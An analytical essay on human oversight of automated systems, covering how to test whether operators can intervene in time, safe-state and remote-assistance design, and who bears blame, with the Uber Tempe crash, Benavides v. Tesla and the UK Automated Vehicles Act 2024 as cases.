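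Checklists take little effort, but oversight can fail even when every box is ticked. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need people who know how to design them, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Fairness is another problem because it has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

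Without a clear standard, an organisation can claim afterwards that whatever it did was the best possible approach. The same uncertainty may discourage small firms from using AI, since they can't afford a compliance department to work out what the law requires.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. Boeing, for example, could have ticked boxes for a cut-off switch, a written procedure and trained pilots. It would be better to decide whether an experiment is necessary based on the potential harm. The nuclear guide already combines the two methods in this way, because its criteria include a demonstration, with more rigour required when time is short or the action is complicated.

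Trials are easier to run for file review than for a reactor. If a duty requires reviewers to catch 90 per cent of a certain kind of error, a reviewer who catches all of 29 randomly chosen planted errors has passed with 95 per cent confidence, because someone with a true rate of 90 per cent or less would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. The test needs 46 errors if one miss is allowed, and 61 if two are. An employer could run it over a few weeks of ordinary work. The result would apply only to that kind of error and that workload.

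### Able to act, with nothing useful to do

The framework by Gaube and colleagues gives testers a better list of things to test, although it does not set a pass mark. For monitoring, the list covers whether the information is available, whether the overseer can pick out the relevant signs, and whether the overseer interprets them correctly. For intervening, there are two conditions. Oversight capability concerns the person, including their authority, skill, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with others. Intervention feasibility concerns whether the action is available, addresses the risk and is worth its drawbacks and side effects at that moment.

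"Feasibility" is narrower here than in the NRC's guide, where an action is feasible if a crew has shown it can complete it in time. The narrower meaning is useful because it separates two failures that look alike afterwards. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cut-off switches and used them, but by then nobody could turn the wheel meant to replace the motor. More training on the switches would not have made the wheel easier to turn. Similarly, a benefits reviewer may notice a wrong refusal and have the authority to reverse it, but find that the payment system accepts no changes until next month.

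Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which organisations describe the task, the AI system, the overseers and each step from monitoring to intervention. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found by writing down who did what that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An organisation can find this sort of flaw in an afternoon, before paying for an experiment.

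The template can't show that the oversight works, because the people who fill it in may be wrong about how their colleagues behave. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and somebody still has to measure that reduction. They also leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

### When stopping is dangerous

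If a person can't intervene in time, the obvious alternative is for the machine to put itself into a safe state. This works well when stopping does little harm, as when a benefits office delays a refusal until someone has checked it and keeps paying the claimant in the meantime.

In a more complicated system, the designer has to work out what "safe" means for each part. One of the manual actions at Wolf Creek shuts off the air supply to equipment inside the reactor building. Some valves there close when they lose air and others open, so Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation checked dozens of components to confirm that none would end up in a harmful position. A reactor also needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. Similarly, switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose but eventually leaves the patient without insulin.

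An automatic response that is right for most emergencies can still be wrong for a particular one. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision. Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software so that its cars would stay where they were after such a crash. A safe state therefore needs testing as much as a human response does, including in situations where the assumptions behind it are false.

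### Buying more time

Slowing a system down can give people enough time to meet a duty they otherwise could not. A car that can see 250 metres ahead covers that distance in about 7 seconds at 130 km/h and in 15 seconds at 60 km/h. With the invented takeover times used earlier, which have a median of 3 seconds, the share of drivers who respond too late falls from nearly 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But a car travelling at 60 km/h on a fast motorway endangers the traffic behind it, and an aircraft that flies too slowly will stall. Slowing down also gives people no extra time to deal with faults that develop at the same rate whatever the speed, such as a battery fire.

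Narrowing a system's range of operation helps if the difficult cases are predictable. A car maker might allow automated driving only in dry weather, or an agency might let an algorithm approve claims but not refuse them. The system must then detect when it has left its permitted range. If the operator has to notice that it has started to snow, they have the same monitoring duty as before.

Earlier warnings don't change the system's speed or range, but engineers can provide them only for problems they can detect or predict. Warning on weaker evidence also produces more false alarms. An earlier warning adds to the time budget only if somebody is responsible for reading it and knows what to do next, which was not the case with Knight Capital's early emails.

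### Sharing control or calling someone else

A person may be able to correct part of what a machine is doing without taking over the whole task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car parking itself. If children approach, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can steer for a moment or tell it to turn sooner. The car then resumes parking. These interventions take less skill than parking by hand and avoid the disruption of an emergency stop.

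Herrmann wants such interventions to end automatically, so that people can't forget to switch the system back on. This works for a parking car but is dangerous when the reason for intervening remains. MCAS behaved much like this. A pilot could correct the trim temporarily, but the software then resumed with the same faulty reading. When a person intervenes because they distrust a sensor, the system should stay off until someone deliberately turns it back on. Shared control also fails when the person and the machine work against each other, or when neither is clearly responsible for part of the task.

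Remote assistance moves the duty to intervene to someone who is awake, trained and already at a desk. It suits a stationary vehicle that needs a decision, such as whether it may drive around a fallen branch. It is much less suitable for steering in an emergency. If the video and the reply are delayed by a total of half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about seven metres before the remote driver's command takes effect. The connection may also fail altogether.

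Remote assistants also usually cover several vehicles. If one person looks after 20 cars and each asks a one-minute question once an hour, the assistant is busy for a third of the time. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 ask at once, the last car waits nearly 20 minutes. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of requests from Waymo's driverless taxis, and the company said that slow replies had added to the congestion. Testing one assistant with one car would not have revealed this problem, so the test has to include all the cars needing help at once.

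### Withholding deployment

If none of these changes leaves enough time or a safe way to stop, the remaining option is not to use the system, at least for that task. Bainbridge recommended this for plants where a fast failure would be unacceptable and engineers could not protect against it automatically. Gaube and colleagues raise a similar doubt about systems of many interacting AI agents, where real-time oversight may be infeasible and designers may need to build in limits before anyone uses the systems.

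Withholding a system also has drawbacks, because people keep using whatever they used before. Suppose an agency's staff, working alone, decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly, and an algorithm would decide 2 per cent wrongly. Rejecting the algorithm because its reviewers catch no errors would mean 80 more wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims. There may be good reasons to accept that, such as when the algorithm's mistakes are more harmful or fall mostly on one group. But if the agency uses the algorithm, it should justify that choice by the algorithm's record without a reviewer, and leave the reviewer out of its safety case.

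## Who answers when the human fails to intervene

Many organisations rely on supervisors whose abilities they have never tested, and after an accident someone has to decide whether the supervisor was to blame. The ethical principle "ought implies can" holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so nobody deserves blame for failing to do it. If a car hands control to its driver half a second before it hits a lorry, the driver has done nothing wrong by failing to steer clear.

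The principle excuses less than it seems to, because people can make themselves unable to intervene. A sleeping driver can't brake, but could have stopped to rest when they began to feel drowsy. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following a failure back to a moment when the person still had a choice. Tracing is fair only if the person could have foreseen the danger at that moment and had a reasonable alternative. Someone who starts a film on their phone while supervising a car meets both conditions, but a person whose mind drifts after an hour of watching an empty road may meet neither, since people rarely choose to lose concentration and often don't notice that they have.

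Inability also comes in degrees. If one driver in twenty could have avoided a crash, avoiding it was possible, but it would be harsh to blame the other nineteen. Courts often ask instead what a careful and competent person would have done. That standard is fairer, but it can mislead a court that assumes without evidence that careful people usually succeed.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that blame for accidents in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

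One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of a key water level in the control room, and they shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. The accident had begun with a blocked pipe. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with that pipe but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

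Elish finds a similar problem in the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails to take control in that time, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned, even if most pilots would have needed longer.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already traced the overdoses to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about them. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes widely known immediately and they are the only people visibly present.

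Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also stretches the idea in places. Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's self-driving cars, and she suggests that these drivers may also have been crumple zones, because the cars might have been driving in ways people didn't expect. That is possible, but she offers no evidence that it happened. Comparing how much each party could have done to prevent the harm with how much each was held responsible for it helps keep the idea from fitting every accident.

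### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
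|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no conflict with the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
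| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

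When the operator looked up, about one second before impact, she had almost no chance of stopping in time. The car needed about 22 metres to stop on that road, and at its approach speed it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react, she had to see Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact.

But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its data showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. On a tracing account, she is partly to blame because she could have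 left the phone in her bag, even though she could no longer prevent the crash in the last second.

### Did the operator become a crumple zone?

Uber had far more ways to prevent the crash than the operator did, and months to use them. Its self-driving system disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever the system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

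Five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Streetsblog (2019) reported. A camera recorded the operator's face throughout her shifts, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked such recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won an award for her performance. If Uber had watched a few hours of the video, it might have learned about her phone use before the crash.

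The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

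Elish's idea therefore fits the outcome better than the operator's conduct. The operator was partly to blame, because an attentive person in her seat would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber was staffing that seat for thousands of hours, and the NTSB called prolonged distraction like hers a typical effect of automation complacency. If many of the people Uber might have hired would also have become distracted, replacing her would only have delayed a similar crash. Uber could have acted on that risk, but only the operator faced a criminal charge.

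### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil juries can divide fault between a person and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

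Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee's job was to watch the road throughout. The victims' side argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the system had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Fintool gives McGee's share as the remaining 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). These figures imply total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive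 damages. McGee had already settled with the victims' side, while Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side had argued the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. In November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. The appeal was still open at that point, so the result may change.

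### What the 33 per cent means

The jury's percentages are a judgement about how badly each party behaved and how responsibility should follow from that. They don't measure how much of the crash each party caused, because causes don't divide that way. There would probably have been no crash if McGee had watched the road, and there would have been none if the car had stopped at the sign. Each party could have prevented all of the harm, but shares of fault still have to add up to 100 percent.

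The verdict shows that a company can owe damages for a crash even when the driver had a clear duty to prevent it and the jury thought the driver more at fault. But the jury was judging one driver and one design under Florida law, and its split of fault isn't evidence of how often Level 2 drivers fail to intervene or whether a camera would have made McGee look up.

Two groups supporting Tesla object to different parts of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a weak objection to punitive damages, which punish a company's own conduct. A company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than a driver who wasn't looking. The foundation also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a much better reason to overturn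 the award if it were true.

The other objection is to the finding of liability itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with three other business groups, contends that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If an ordinary car would also have hit the Chevrolet, it is harder to say that a defect in Autopilot caused the crash. The victims reply that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. If he took more risks as a result, the comparison should be with how he would have driven without Autopilot. The business groups add that the missing features were not widely available or customary in the industry in 2019, but that isn't decisive, because a whole industry can be careless. The brief's strongest point is that a system that brakes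 for hazards outside the lane could also brake for false alarms and cause rear-end collisions.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The jury in Miami had to divide responsibility after the crash. In Great Britain, Parliament has tried to settle much of the question in advance for cars that drive themselves. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with transition demands. If a car's authorisation requires it to be able to issue them, ministers must impose requirements designed to secure, as far as they consider reasonably practicable, that:

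- anyone who might legally be in charge of the car, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough for that person to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally throughout the period;
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with the situation if nobody takes over.

The section doesn't specify a response time in seconds or the share of people who must be able to meet it. A regulator could satisfy the wording with a period long enough for the average person, and many people would still respond too late.

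Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines the user-in-charge as the person who is in the car and in a position to take control while it drives itself. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The protection can continue briefly after they take over. If the car has already steered onto a collision course when they take the wheel, they commit no offence unless their own driving also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The immunity does not cover offences based on the person's own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence.

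Section 48 ends the user-in-charge's immunity once a properly issued transition demand expires, unless the offence results from the car failing to respond safely when nobody takes over. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, offences arising from where the car has stopped if the user-in-charge chooses to leave it, or cases where they have deliberately tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

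When the lawyers Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) reviewed the Act in August 2025, only Part 7, the general provisions, was in force. Section 7 and the immunity had not yet taken effect. The government planned to implement the Act in 2027.

### A driver who is one second late

Suppose the Act is fully in force and a car gives its user-in-charge ten seconds to take over. She puts away her book, looks for the lorry behind her, and takes the wheel after eleven seconds.

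| What goes wrong | When | Is she immune? |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives into the vehicle ahead | 5 seconds | Yes, because the period has not ended |
| The car swerves into another lane instead of slowing safely | 10.5 seconds | Yes, if the swerve breached the requirement to deal safely with nobody taking over |
| The car slows as its authorisation requires, and a lorry hits it from behind | 10.5 seconds | No, but she may have committed no offence |
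| She takes the wheel and steers into the lorry | 11 seconds | No, and the ordinary law on careless or dangerous driving applies |

If she loses the immunity, prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, and under section 49 the law does not treat the car's behaviour as hers when she didn't bring it about. To claim the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, normally, that the period had not ended. If she relies instead on the car's failure to slow safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases she depends on the car's records, which the manufacturer is likely to control.

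A driver who takes over after 9.9 seconds and one who takes over after 10.1 may have been equally careful, but section 48 can treat them differently. With the invented takeover times used earlier, 80 drivers in every 10,000 would miss a ten-second deadline, some of them because they had prepared properly. With a fixed deadline, drivers can at least know when their immunity ends. Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, by contrast, a driver may have to take over without any request if the need should have been obvious. A British user-in-charge who keeps reading as snow begins to fall would keep the immunity until the car issued a demand and the period ran out.

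The Act would not have protected McGee or the Uber operator. It treats a car as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Drivers of Level 2 cars and safety drivers in test cars therefore keep the full duties of a driver, although they have the harder task of monitoring.

### The case for holding individuals responsible

Individual duties can make people more careful when being careful is a choice. The threat of prosecution may persuade a driver to leave a phone in a bag or stop for the night when tired. A clear personal duty can also give an operator the authority to act. A trader who is responsible for halting a faulty algorithm doesn't have to wait for approval, and can point to the duty if a manager complains about the cost. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't be held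 accountable by society in the same way.

Punishing people after a crash is a poor way to discourage habits that rarely cause one. An operator who watches television on every shift may go years without an accident, so even a severe penalty can seem remote. Regular checks are a better deterrent, and Uber already had the camera it needed to make them. If an employer reviews the video from one shift in 20, chosen at random, someone who uses a phone on every shift has an 87 per cent chance of being caught within 40 shifts.

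Penalties can't deter something people don't choose, such as fading attention. The threat of a penalty may also lead operators to protect themselves at other people's expense. For example, a benefits reviewer who is personally liable for wrong payments but not for wrong refusals has a reason to refuse doubtful claims. A reviewer who has missed an error also has a reason to hide it, even though the employer needs to know about it to fix the system that produced it.

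Most drivers also couldn't pay even a small fraction of $129 million in losses, so someone has to insure them or compensate the victims in another way.

### The case for holding makers and employers responsible

Companies decide how much time operators get to intervene, what the screen shows, how many people are on duty and how much practice they get. Companies can also see patterns across a whole fleet that no single driver would notice. When companies pay for failed interventions, they have a financial reason to make those failures rarer.

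An invented example shows both the value of this liability and its main drawback. A driver-assistance feature prevents 50 deaths a year but causes 10 others by making drivers inattentive. Better driver monitoring would cost the maker $20 million a year and prevent 6 of those 10. If the maker owes $10 million for each death the feature causes, monitoring cuts its liability by $60 million a year, so the maker will install it. If drivers bear all the liability, monitoring saves the maker nothing, and the maker may not install it.

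But even with monitoring, the maker pays $20 million for the equipment and $40 million for the remaining four deaths. If the feature earns less than $60 million a year, the maker will withdraw it, and the 50 people it would have saved will die. This is the strongest form of the business groups' warning that large awards discourage innovation. It is a better argument against damages that far exceed the harm than against all liability, since a maker that pays nothing has no reason to prevent the ten deaths. Large punitive awards are easier to defend if most victims either never sue or settle for too little, because the company would otherwise pay for only part of the harm it does.

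Liability for makers can also encourage them to hand responsibility back to the driver. If a maker's responsibility ended as soon as the driver had control, it would gain by issuing a transition demand at the first sign of trouble. Section 7 limits this by requiring the car to keep driving safely for a sufficiently long period after the demand, although it doesn't prevent a car from issuing too many demands. A maker could also avoid the Act's system by selling a capable car as Level 2, which leaves the driver legally responsible for watching it. Verdicts like the one against Tesla make this riskier.

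Drivers may take less care if they know the manufacturer will pay, though most still have their own lives to protect. A reviewer at a desk faces no such danger, so an employer that accepts liability will want to monitor its staff more closely. Closer monitoring can improve oversight if the employer uses what it learns to change workloads and displays, but if it only collects evidence against individual reviewers, it shifts the blame back to them.
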